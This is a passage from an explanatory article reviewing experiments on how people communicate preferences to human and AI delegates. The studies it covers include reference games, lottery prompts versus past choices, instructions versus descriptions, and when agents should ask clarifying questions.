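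The shortening is specific to each figure, so boredom doesn't explain it. Hawkins and colleagues found that directors shortened a description more if the matcher had got that figure right the last time, and that this effect didn't carry over to whichever figure came next. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) compared figures that pairs discussed repeatedly with control figures, and found that speakers selectively used fewer words for the figures they had discussed before.

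Between the first round and the last, directors dropped 94% of their pronouns but only 59% of their nouns, and they tended to drop whole phrases at once. The most distinctive word in a first description (the one the director had used for the fewest figures) was still there in the last round in roughly 24% to 31% of cases, compared with 3% to 7% for a word picked at random. A traveller with few words to spare might likewise keep distinctive requests and leave out "I'd like a reasonable price", which applies to nearly everyone.

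The labels are also partly private to each pair. Pairs that start with similar descriptions can settle on different names for the same figure, and a newcomer won't know what they agreed. According to *From partners to populations* (2021), conventions formed with one partner don't necessarily transfer to another, which experimenters can test by replacing the listener after six rounds. If a pair needs only two words after an hour together, that is therefore weak evidence that two words would be enough for a stranger.

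One way reference games are easier than most delegation is that the director can see the exact target. A traveller, by contrast, often can't describe the ideal ticket before seeing what is on sale. The published averages also slightly overstate how well people do, because Hawkins and colleagues left out eight pairs that kept choosing wrongly and seemed to be guessing or rushing. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of how language changes, but a baseline for delegation should include such pairs, since real delegates sometimes rush too.

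### When repetition helps

In a reference game, saying less is usually a sign of progress, but ordinary conversation is more redundant. *Experimentally Evaluating Communicative Strategies* (Walker, 1994) reports that about 12% of the utterances in 55 problem-solving dialogues from a radio show offering financial advice to callers repeated, paraphrased or spelled out something the speakers had already established. People also do this on the way to work, for example by saying "Let's walk along Walnut Street, it's shorter" to a colleague who already knows that it's shorter.

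Walker's explanation is limited attention. The colleague knows the fact but may not have it in mind when deciding, and the reminder saves them the effort of recalling it.

Walker tested the idea on pairs of computer programs, not on people. Each pair had to agree on furniture for a two-room house, and each item was worth a number of points that both programs had in memory from the start. A program could use only the facts within a certain radius of its current position in memory. Walker varied this radius from 1 (very little attention) to 16 (access to everything) and simulated 100 dialogues at each setting. The score was the value of the finished plan minus penalties for sending messages, drawing inferences and searching memory.

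Walker compared the plainest strategy, proposing items and saying nothing else, with two wordier ones. One added a reminder of the item's value to each proposal. In the other, a program confirmed after each agreement that the item was no longer available. The table shows the radii at which each kind of reminder changed the score.

| How the task was scored | Reminder of the item's value | Reminder that the item is used up |
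|---|---|---|
| Every valid item counts | Helped at 3 and above | Hurt at 1 to 5 |
| One mistake ruins the whole plan | Hurt at 1 and 2, helped at 5, 6, 7 and 11 | Helped at 3 to 6 |
| Both programs must have the same reasons | Helped at 2 to 11 | Hurt at low settings |

Reminders hurt performance when they pushed more useful facts out of a small memory. For example, storing "the green rug is gone" could erase a program's record of what the couch was worth.

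A longer follow-up, Walker's *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, used 200 dialogues per setting and varied the penalties for messages, inferences and memory searches. With no penalties, reminders of value made no significant difference in the simplest task, so their benefit for that task in the earlier simulations came from saving effort, not from better plans. But when both programs had to share the same reasons, reminders raised scores at low and medium attention, even with a penalty of 10 points per message. Each item in the game was worth between 10 and 56 points.

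In another version, the programs earned a bonus for matching colours across the two rooms. Reminders of earlier decisions helped in this version even when attention was nearly unlimited. With many facts available, the two programs could each spot a different match, and the reminder directed both to the same one.

These results follow from Walker's model of memory, so they can't show how much real people benefit from reminders. But they are a reason not to treat every repeated fact as waste. Under a tight word limit, principals may drop reminders first, which matters most when the delegate has to keep many things in mind. Keeping the message on the delegate's screen reduces how much they have to remember. It also makes the comparison with an AI system fairer, because the system normally has access to the full text.

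### From human pairs to human-AI pairs

*Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) is an early comparison of human and AI partners. It adapted the board game Gnomes at Night, in which two players take turns moving one token through a maze to find treasure. Each player sees different walls, and only one knows where the treasure is. The 150 participants played five rounds with another person, an agent that could exchange messages, or the same agent muted.

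Pairs with the talking agent reached the treasure in fewer turns than pairs with the mute one in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was statistically significant. Pairs of people took even fewer turns. But in four of the five rounds, a person with the talking agent finished in less time than two people did, perhaps because people take longer to type. The agent sent about twice as many messages as its human partner, and its messages were about twice as long.

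The design of the agent accounts for some of the gap. It used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI language model, to reduce each incoming message to one of nine signals: five moves (including staying put), acceptance, rejection, a question or nothing. The agent's planner therefore received at most log₂9, or about 3.2 bits, per message, however much the partner typed. Human pairs did far better in the fifth round, where a long wall blocked the way to the treasure and the players had to plan several moves ahead. The talking agent had no advantage over the mute one in that round.

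Chen and colleagues didn't test human pairs who couldn't type messages to each other, so their experiment can't show how much the messages helped the people. Even without messages, two people may learn a lot from watching each other's moves.

Later researchers went back to reference games with much more capable models. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs identify each of ten tangrams five times, swapping roles after every figure. They kept data from 109 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or OpenAI's GPT-5. In the last column of the table, the floor is random guessing (10%) and the ceiling is 100%.

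| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block | Final share of achievable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.92 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | Ended at about 30 | 0.67 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | 0.99 |

The two copies of GPT-5 ended up more accurate than the people but saved almost no words. The mixed pairs did worst, although people and GPT-5 had each done well with their own kind. People mostly compared the figures to things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 mostly listed triangles and diamonds.

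Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions short, and shorten them further as the game went on. The mixed pairs' messages became as short as those of human pairs. Their accuracy improved but stayed well below that of human pairs, so the prompt changed GPT-5's style more than its interpretation of the figures.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment that allowed free conversation. Each of 89 pairs had four rounds to put pictures of twelve baskets in order. Some pairs included GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. Only human pairs became significantly more accurate, rising from 80% to over 90% while using about 75 fewer words each round. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points per round. The model sometimes described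 the baskets in the wrong order, a failure of ability that a shared vocabulary would not fix.

Two copies of GPT-5.2 also got worse over the rounds, from 92% to 77%, which seems to contradict the near-perfect result for two copies of GPT-5. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, looked for the reason in 40 more sessions, all between two copies of the same model. Half the sessions used a prompt that asked the models to be informative but concise, and the rest used one that explicitly told them to shorten their descriptions from round to round.

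With the first prompt, GPT-5.2 used about 1,250 words per round and GPT-5.5 about 710. The explicit prompt cut these to about 465 and 173. By the last round, GPT-5.5 described each basket in fewer than three words, with 97.5% accuracy. Accuracy was high under both prompts, possibly because the models had access to the pictures and corrections from earlier rounds, which the models in the original basket experiment did not.

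The two prompts also differed in format and in other instructions, so the request for brevity may not explain the whole difference. The sessions also didn't include any people, who might not have understood a label such as "rect picnic". Training may work better than prompting. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports that models trained on both success and message cost learned to use fewer words with human partners. However, Jones and colleagues point out that the model always described and the person always listened.

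### A protocol for human pairs

None of these experiments directly measures how well a person can convey a preference to a stranger in a fixed number of words. An experiment based on the flight example can measure this with groups of eight people, half of them principals and half delegates.

Before each round, every principal gets a new preference card, which the delegate doesn't see. One card might list a cost of $30 for each hour of layover beyond six, $80 for a change of airport and $60 for an arrival after midnight. Another might list no cost for layovers but one for early departures. The principal writes a single message without seeing any flights. The delegate then uses it to book ten trips, each from a fresh list of eight itineraries.

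The message cap is 0, 5, 20 or 60 words. People will run words together to get around a word limit, so the text box should also limit characters. The table shows one way to assign partners and caps. Letters stand for delegates and numbers for word caps.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | A, 0 | B, 20 | C, 60 | D, 5 |
| Principal 2 | B, 60 | A, 5 | D, 0 | C, 20 |
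| Principal 3 | C, 5 | D, 60 | A, 20 | B, 0 |
| Principal 4 | D, 20 | C, 0 | B, 5 | A, 60 |

Every principal works with every delegate once, and everyone works under each cap once. Each cap appears once in each round, so practice can't make one cap look better than another. A principal who does well with four different delegates probably writes clearly, whereas fixed pairs would make it impossible to separate the writer's skill from the reader's. Four rounds are too few to rank individuals reliably, but they keep one unusually good pair from deciding the result for a cap.

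Both partners receive the same bonus, calculated from the principal's card. A flat fee, like the $12 an hour in the first basket experiment, gives delegates no financial reason to read the message carefully. Neither partner learns the results until the end, because delegates who saw them would gradually work out which preferences are common, and the floor would rise during the experiment.

The zero-word condition provides that floor. Its delegates know that the traveller has a private card and what kinds of costs cards can contain, but not which costs apply. For the ceiling, each delegate books one more set of trips at the end with the card in full view. The experimenter can then plot the share of achievable gain against the cap.

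Ten groups, or 80 people, would give 40 results per cap. If the share varies between pairings with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the results are roughly independent, the average for each cap has a standard error of 0.04. A true difference of 0.16 between two caps would then be statistically significant about four times in five.

To measure private conventions, a second set of pairs stays together for all the rounds, then switches partners for one extra round. The cards should repeat the same few dislikes, so that a pair can coin a phrase like "no zombie flights" for arrivals at three in the morning and reuse it. If fixed pairs do as well with five words as rotating pairs do with twenty, their shared history saves them about fifteen words. The drop in performance after the switch shows how much of that saving depended on conventions private to the pair.

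Recruitment also affects the baseline. Zeng and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers in the United States for the basket experiment, and Jones and colleagues used undergraduates from a single institution. People in such groups already share a great deal of background, so adding a group of delegates from another country would show how much the result depends on a common culture. Online delegates can also paste the message into a chatbot, and the baseline would then no longer measure human performance, so at least some sessions should be supervised.

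The experimenter can afterwards give the same messages and flight lists to an AI delegate without recruiting anyone new. Since the words are identical, any difference in the results comes from the delegate. The comparison slightly favours human delegates, because the principals were writing for a human. The experimenter should therefore tell another group of principals that they are writing for an AI system. Jones and colleagues found that people wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, even without being told which kind of partner they had.

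## Comparing written instructions with examples and past choices

Everyone in the flight protocol has to put their wishes into words. A principal can also communicate a preference by making a few choices and letting the delegate infer it. Economists call the preferences people describe *stated preferences* and those inferred from their choices *revealed preferences*. Ellis and Huang compared the two in their lottery experiment, using the same people, AI model and test questions for both.

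### The lottery experiment step by step

Each of the 267 participants first saw 13 pairs of lotteries. Two pairs were easy, with one lottery plainly better, and five were hard, with mostly close average winnings and no simple shortcut to the answer. The other six tested for "behavioural effects", or departures from standard economic theory. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but choose the larger prize when the chances fall to 25% and 20%. Under the standard theory, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change anyone's choice.

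Participants then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their 13 choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Next, they decided whether an agent acting for them should get the prompt or the list of choices. They then made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang didn't tell them that the agent's choices would be checked against these, so they had no reason to make their new choices match their prompt.

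The agents' decisions affected participants' pay, so a careless prompt could cost its writer money. Each participant received a $5 fee plus the winnings from one lottery, drawn at random from one of four sets of decisions. One set was the participant's own new choices. The others came from an agent with the prompt, an agent with the past choices, and an agent with whichever of the two the participant had selected.

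The table shows how often agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices. The middle column counts one bit per choice and, as a rough guide, one bit per character of a person's own text.

| What the agent had about the person | Most it could contain about them | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 2 bits | 68% |
| Two choices on hard or behavioural questions | 2 bits | About 71% |
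| The person's prompt (239 characters on average) | About 240 bits | 71% |
| A description an AI model wrote from the 13 choices (1,546 characters) | 13 bits | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 13 bits | 74% |

The AI-written description can't contain more than 13 bits about the person, however long it is, because the model that wrote it was given only their 13 answers. Past choices scored higher than prompts on every kind of question: 99% against 95% on easy ones, 70% against 66% on behavioural ones and 69% against 66% on hard ones.

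### What two choices can replace

Two binary answers raised the agent's score about six points above the floor, and the other eleven added only about three more. The kind of question matters because an answer that nearly everyone gives provides almost no information.

The experiment shows that, for this test, most of the effort of writing a prompt was unnecessary once somebody had good questions ready. The average prompt may still have contained far more than two bits about its writer's preferences, including much that these 13 test questions never called for.

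Finding those questions also takes work. Ellis and Huang spread all ten possible pairs of hard questions evenly across participants rather than searching for the best pair, so an average pair was enough. But they took their list of questions on which people waver from Agranov and Ortoleva, and few everyday tasks come with such a list.

"Matched the prompt" means that Ellis and Huang found no significant difference between two past choices and the prompt. In their main comparison of prompts with past choices, the standard error of the gap was 0.9 percentage points. If the comparison with two choices is about as precise, two choices could be almost two points worse than the prompt, nearly a third of the prompt's improvement over the floor.

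The test also favoured past choices because the new questions closely resembled the old ones. Most had slightly different amounts and some had stakes ten times higher, so an agent could often find a near-copy of the question in the person's record. A record of someone's flight choices may not help an agent choose hotels, though a prompt written for flights might. On the other hand, the prompt writers had just seen 13 sample questions, more than most people have in front of them when they write to an agent.

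Prompts seem to have done worse more because of how people wrote them than because of how the agent interpreted them. The same agent did nearly as well with an AI-written description as with the choices, so text can convey the information. People used the words "highest" and "chance" five times as often as the AI model did, and the model used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did. The gap between the two agents tended to be smaller for people whose prompts were closer in meaning to the AI-written version, but this similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap.

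Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and found much the same pattern, except that the descriptions GPT-5.4 wrote from people's choices reached a match rate of only 71%, no better than people's own prompts. When GPT-5.4 read Claude's descriptions instead, it reached 74%. Claude's descriptions were therefore useful to a model other than Claude, but model-written descriptions aren't always better than people's own prompts.

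### Differences between people

Past choices predicted better than the prompt for 46% of participants, the prompt predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Chance alone could produce nearly the same split, so this is weak evidence that some people are better at stating their preferences and others at showing them.

The two agents disagreed on 25% of the questions, or about three per person. Since each question has only two answers, one agent is right whenever they disagree. The overall gap of 3.4 points implies that the agent with past choices was right in about 57% of the disagreements. Even if that chance were the same for everyone, the agent with past choices would score higher for about 49% of people, lower for 29% and the same for 22%.

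The behavioural effects are better evidence of real differences. Each person could show up to four of them in the first 13 choices. Among the 25% who showed none, Ellis and Huang found no significant gap in match rate between prompts and past choices. Each effect a person showed was associated with a drop in the match rate of 4.1 points for prompts and 2.6 points for past choices. For someone with all four, their estimates are about 61% with a prompt and 68% with past choices. If these people were answering at random, both rates would move towards 50% and the gap wouldn't widen.

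Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences. Someone who follows the standard theory has to convey little more than how much they dislike risk. Someone who also treats small chances differently from large ones has to notice and explain this too, though their choices reflect it anyway.

People were not good at picking whether a written prompt or their past choices would predict them better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better source for their agent, which is not significantly different from chance (*p* = 0.133). Most people, 82%, did pick the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those who picked the prompt expected it to do better, but on average it did worse even for them. Those who picked past choices were right on average but greatly overestimated the advantage.

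People may still have insight into their own communication despite this result, because with only about three disagreements per person, which agent came out ahead depended heavily on luck. Still, they would have done better by always handing over past choices, which would have been right in 46 of the 74 cases without a tie (62%).

In an earlier version of the study, with 147 participants, an agent given both the written prompt and the past choices did significantly worse than one given the choices alone. In the later version, when the two sources pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time, although the prompt was the less accurate guide. Ellis and Huang connect the gap between the models to differences in how the two companies train them, but they didn't test that explanation.

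### Time, effort and the choice of measure

Ellis and Huang measured accuracy, but a principal also cares how tiring a method is. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, put both into one objective, to be made as small as possible:

α · (cost of specifying the task) + β · (disagreement between delegate and person).

Effort could be measured by the number of words typed, and the weights α and β reflect how much the person minds effort and errors. Li and colleagues avoided choosing the weights by giving every method five minutes. They had 388 participants convey their preferences about which articles to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 then estimated the probability that the person would answer "yes" to each new case.

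They scored each method by its average improvement over no information across the five minutes, so informing the model early raised a method's score. Having GPT-4 ask the person questions or present sample cases scored higher than having the person write a paragraph in seven of ten comparisons, though not all of the differences were significant. People also found it no more demanding than writing, and usually less so.

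In the email task, written paragraphs did slightly worse than no message. The difference may be noise, but some people also stated rules they didn't follow. One wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". A delegate that faithfully follows such a prompt will make mistakes.

Prompts looked much better in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), in which 37 people with no programming experience built filters for the comments under videos about gun control. Each participant first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove" to create an answer key, then had 15 minutes with each of three tools. One tool learned from comments they labelled, another applied keyword rules they wrote, and the third passed their written prompts to GPT-4.

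Filters based on prompts had the best F₁ score, which combines what share of unwanted comments a filter catches with what share of its removals are correct. They beat filters based on labels by 0.14 and those based on rules by 0.11. On average, prompt-based filters reached 95% of their best score within five minutes.

However, accuracy, which here means the same thing as the match rate, was almost identical for all three tools. The average participant wanted to remove 35 of the 100 comments. Prompts caught about seven more of these than labels did, so to have the same accuracy, they must also have removed about seven more comments that the person wanted to keep. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error bothers the person more. It may suit a video maker who gets threats and would accept losing some harmless comments, but not one who wants a lively debate.

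Wang and colleagues also used a different model for each kind of message. They gave the prompts to GPT-4 but trained a much simpler statistical model on the labels, and that model had little information about the world beyond the meanings of words. Ellis and Huang gave both kinds of message to the same model, so their experiment is the fairer test of prompts against choices. The experiment by Wang and colleagues is more informative about the tools people could get at the time.

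Participants found labelling significantly less demanding and frustrating than writing prompts or rules, despite its lower score. When asked which tool they would use in real life, they showed no clear preference.

The number of examples can matter more than the form. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how fast a kitchen robot should move, how close it should come to them and how often it should announce what it is doing. A questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average. Free comments, by speech or text, took 6 minutes and 16 seconds and averaged 73 words. A full set of comparisons between pairs of settings would have taken 153 questions, and participants answered about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes.

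Participants rated the comparisons as the most burdensome method by far. But the 41 comparisons took 30 minutes, or about 44 seconds each, so the free comments took as long as eight or nine comparisons. If two well-chosen comparisons were enough, as with the lotteries, they would take a minute and a half. Nobody has shown that two would be enough for a kitchen robot, and Shankar and colleagues compared the burden of the methods but did not test whether they produced equally good behaviour.

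### Saying what to do or what matters

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of written message. *Instructions* name an action to take, such as "Pick the spotted red mushroom", while *descriptions* tell the delegate how valuable something is, such as "Green mushrooms are tasty". Critch and Krueger use "instruction" more broadly.

Their model is a mushroom-picking game. A guide who knows the value of every mushroom sends one message to a tourist, who then picks one mushroom from each patch they visit. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. The *horizon* *H* is the number of patches the tourist will visit with only that message to go on, and it serves as a measure of the delegate's autonomy. The average value of a message is

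*U* = (1/*H*) · *U*(present) + (1 − 1/*H*) · *U*(future),

where *U*(present) is the expected reward in the patch the guide can see and *U*(future) is the expected reward in a random later patch. With *H* = 1, only the present patch counts. As *H* grows, the present patch matters less and less.

For example, suppose there are nine mushrooms, one for each combination of three colours and three patterns. Green adds 2 points, blue subtracts 2 and red adds nothing. Spots add 1 point, stripes subtract 1 and a plain cap adds nothing. Every patch has three different mushrooms, and the first contains a spotted red (+1), a spotted blue (−1) and a striped red (−1). The tourist acts on the message where it applies and otherwise picks at random. The table shows the expected total for three messages.

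| Message | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the spotted red one" | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 11.2 |

The instruction is perfect for the first patch, but the spotted red mushroom appears in only a third of later ones. The message about green doesn't help with the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but 76% of later patches have at least one. With three or more patches, it is the best of the three messages. Descriptions become more useful as situations vary because a feature such as colour appears in many more situations than any particular option does.

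Sumers and colleagues tested whether people adapt in this way. They analysed 2,772 messages from 99 participants, who advised tourists visiting one, two or four patches and chose each message from a menu of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. Participants mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more than one, and all but three participants used both.

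Simulated delegates then chose mushrooms in random later patches. Picking at random earns 0 on average, and always picking the best mushroom earns 1.75. A delegate that took each message literally earned 0.79, or 45% of the achievable gain. One that also considered why the guide had chosen that message earned 0.94, or 54%. For example, it can infer from "pick the spotted red one" that the other mushrooms in view are probably worse, and so learn about the value of their colours and patterns. One choice from a menu of 25 conveys at most 4.6 bits.

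The better delegate had to infer how far ahead the guide was thinking. Delegates that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the horizon. Someone who says "take the left-hand one" may mean only this time, in which case a delegate that treats it as a lasting preference will misunderstand what they want.

The game makes describing easy because the menu lists every feature and both sides understand it the same way. Real principals have to think of the features themselves and may leave some out. *Show or Tell?*, a 2020 experiment in which people taught others the value of objects, found this problem even in a simple setting. Many teachers who could chat said immediately that pink circles were the most valuable, but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. *Show or Tell?* concludes that demonstrations are more robust than language when teacher and learner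 see different things, but that language is more precise when it succeeds.

*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar trade-off in simulations of teachers and learners. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks, but as tasks got harder, demonstrations became less effective and language became more effective. This fits the lottery result, since Ellis and Huang's test questions closely resembled the examples. It also suggests that the advantage of past choices could shrink or reverse when new decisions look less like old ones, which the lottery experiment couldn't show.

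### Preferences with many dimensions

Some preferences are hard to convey in any form because too many things matter at once. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, models this with people looking for a partner. They can meet a few candidates in person, or have their AI stand-in compared with those of a huge number of candidates. Liang applies the same model to buying a home, where a family either visits a few houses or describes its ideal home to an AI system that searches thousands.

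This model represents each person or house as a point with *k* coordinates, one per attribute. The ideal is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, and candidates are spread evenly through the ball. Candidates closer to the centre are better. Someone who meets candidates in person sees exactly how far each one is from the ideal. The AI system observes every attribute of both the ideal and the candidates with a random error of variance σ², and picks the candidate that appears closest to the ideal.

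Liang proves that for any amount of error, some finite number of in-person meetings beats the AI system, even if the system can search infinitely many candidates. This is because a large enough search eventually finds a candidate who looks perfect but isn't. The number of meetings needed is 17 with one attribute and σ = 0.05. It falls to two when *k* is large enough. In a simulation with σ² = 0.05, choosing the better of two people met in person beat an AI search of 10,000 candidates when at least 150 attributes mattered.

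"Beat" is a strong word for what happens at that point. The average distance to a randomly chosen candidate is *k*/(*k* + 1), and meeting a second one reduces it by

*k* / ((2*k* + 1)(*k* + 1)).

With 150 attributes, that is a drop from 0.993 to 0.990. The AI search does about equally well, so both methods are barely better than picking someone at random. A delegate that knew the ideal and the candidates exactly could find someone among the 10,000 at a distance of about 0.937. The imperfect delegate therefore achieves only about 6% of the possible gain, and better information about what the person wants would help far more than a longer list of candidates.

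The result depends on how error grows with complexity. As Liang adds attributes, candidates stay within the same ball, so they differ less on each attribute. With 150 attributes, the typical spread is about 0.08 per attribute, while the combined error is about 0.32. If the error per attribute shrank in proportion to the spread, an AI system with enough candidates could keep a real advantage over two meetings. The attributes also have to matter separately. If ten of them predict the other 140, the problem effectively has ten dimensions.

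Using the AI system to shortlist homes may not help much either. Liang conjectures that with very many attributes, a shortlist is hardly better than a random sample, so a family would do better to visit one more house than to use the AI search. This seems too pessimistic for homes, because price, location and number of bedrooms are easy to state and rule out most of the market.

### Which form suits which task

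The table matches tasks to the form of message the evidence favours. Most rows depend on a single experiment or model, so they are hypotheses to test.

| Task | Form to try first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One decision, with the options in view | An instruction that names the option | Sumers and colleagues' model |
| Many similar decisions, with known questions on which people differ | A few past choices on those questions | Ellis and Huang |
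| Many varied decisions, and the principal can say what matters | A description of what is valuable and how much | Sumers and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Avoiding one particular topic or event | A rule, such as a list of keywords | Wang and colleagues |
| A taste the principal recognises but can't explain | Labelled examples | Wang and colleagues |
| A few settings with known options | A short questionnaire | Shankar and colleagues |
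| A choice in which very many separate things matter | A look at some options in person | Liang's model |

The rows from Wang and colleagues reflect what participants found easiest. One participant said that blocking a thousand offensive words with rules means listing all thousand, while a language model can generalize from ten examples. Another saw no point in making dozens of small decisions about comments when they already knew what they wanted to say.

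People also mix forms when the tools allow it. When participants got stuck with prompts, they pasted in comments that the filter had misjudged, or listed words as if they were writing rules. The best form can also change during a conversation. In a user study of recommendation systems, *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that early on, people mostly preferred discussing attributes, such as genre or price range, to reacting to particular items, and that no single approach worked well throughout.

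A principal can't easily find out by trial which form works better for them. Reliably detecting a gap as small as the one between prompts and past choices in the lottery experiment would take about 400 disagreements between the two agents, which would arise over some 1,600 decisions. When the gap is that small, the principal may as well use whichever form takes less effort.

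## Measuring what questions from the delegate are worth

A delegate that isn't sure what the principal wants can ask. The traveller doesn't have to foresee long layovers if the agent asks about them before it pays. But each question takes some of the traveller's time, and an agent that asks about everything saves the traveller little work. Nayebi's bounds are on the number of bits two sides must exchange to agree, and they don't measure how much those bits are worth. To decide whether to ask a question, the delegate needs to know how much the answer would improve its decision.

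### The price of an answer

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a method from 1960s decision theory to AI agents. The agent works out the expected result of its best action given what it believes now, V(now). It then imagines each possible answer, works out the expected result of the best action after hearing it, and averages these results by the probability of each answer. If a question costs the principal *c*, then

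net value = Σ *p*(answer) · V(after that answer) − V(now) − *c*.

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and stops asking when no question has a net value above zero.

Suppose two flights are left, both on the same airline. The late one costs $500 and lands at 9 p.m., and the early one costs $620 and lands at noon. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the traveller has to be in Washington by the evening, in which case the late flight would cost them another $600 in missed business. Answering a question takes $5 worth of the traveller's time.

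Beyond the $500 fare, the late flight costs an average of 0.3 × $600 = $180 and the early flight costs $120, so an agent that doesn't ask books the early flight. If it asks about the deadline, it books the early flight only when the traveller needs it, and the average extra cost is 0.3 × $120 = $36. The answer is therefore worth $120 − $36 = $84.

| Question | Information in the answer | Value | Value minus cost |
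|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you have to arrive by the evening?" | 0.88 bits | $84 | $79 |
| "Which of these two airlines do you prefer?" | 1 bit | $0 | −$5 |
| "Window or aisle?" | 1 bit | $3 | −$2 |

The answer about airlines contains more information than the one about the deadline, but it can't change the booking. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same contrast to distinguish information from usefulness. The answer about the seat can change the booking, but if the right seat is worth $6 to the traveller and the agent would guess correctly half the time, the answer saves only $3 on average.

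Many systems ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, which ignores the stakes. If the chance of a deadline were only 5%, the agent would be 95% sure that the late flight was right, and a system with a 90% threshold would book it without asking. The question would still be worth $24. In this example, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a deadline is between about 1% and 96%.

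Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and predict the user's answers. They tested the method on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, choosing flights and shopping online. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points where questions were expensive. (A correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10.)

The formula assumes that the delegate makes the best use of the answer, but a real one may not. Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore measure a question's value for a particular agent. They run the agent twice from the same point in a conversation, once with the question inserted and once without, and compare the results. The agent can still ask questions in the second run, so the difference is what the inserted question adds beyond its own questions. The difference can be negative if the agent misuses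 the answer.

They then use these differences to train both the agent and a small controller that decides when to ask. The two have to learn together, because a question loses value if the agent gets better at doing the task without the answer. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, this method had the highest average score in all ten test settings, and in a travel-planning test it beat the next-best method by 13.2 percentage points.

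### Taking a detail out of a complete task

To test questions, experimenters usually take a complete task, remove a detail from the instructions, and give that detail to a user who can answer questions. They then compare results with full instructions, with partial instructions and questions allowed, and with partial instructions alone. With partial instructions alone as the floor and full instructions as the ceiling, the share of achievable gain is the fraction of the loss that the questions recovered. Li and colleagues ran their interviews before any task began, whereas these questions can depend on what the agent finds while working.

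In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built such a test from 500 real problem reports for Python software. Human reviewers had already confirmed that the reports contained enough detail, and automatic tests check whether an agent's repair works. GPT-4o wrote a short, vague version of each report. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user, with access to the full report and the locations of the files to change. It answered only from that material, and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information.

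All six models solved significantly more problems, up to 74% more, when they could ask questions than when they had only the vague report. None did as well as with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, and DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B reached 59% and 54%.

These percentages don't subtract the floor. A model that solved 50% of problems with full reports, 40% with questions and 23% with neither would reach 80% of its full performance, but its share of the achievable gain would be 0.63.

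The prompt in this experiment also required the agents to ask questions. Without that requirement, they almost never did. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each agent either a complete or a vague report and let it choose whether to ask. The table shows how often four of the models failed to ask about a vague report ("missed") and how often they asked about a complete one ("needless"). The neutral prompt told them they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one told them that asking was critical to success.

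| Model | Neutral: missed | Neutral: needless | Strong: missed | Strong: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at telling the two kinds of report apart without asking more unnecessary questions. The strong prompt made Llama ask about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked.

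When required to ask questions, Qwen asked the user about six per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four. Both gained about the same amount of information, measured by how much the answers changed a numerical summary of the information each model had. The Claude models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about code details that a user would be unlikely to know.

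Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally vague reports contain more code snippets and error messages than GPT-4o's vague versions did. An agent given a real vague report would start with more information, so answers to its questions would probably add less. The researchers also warn that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

### Real people are worse at answering

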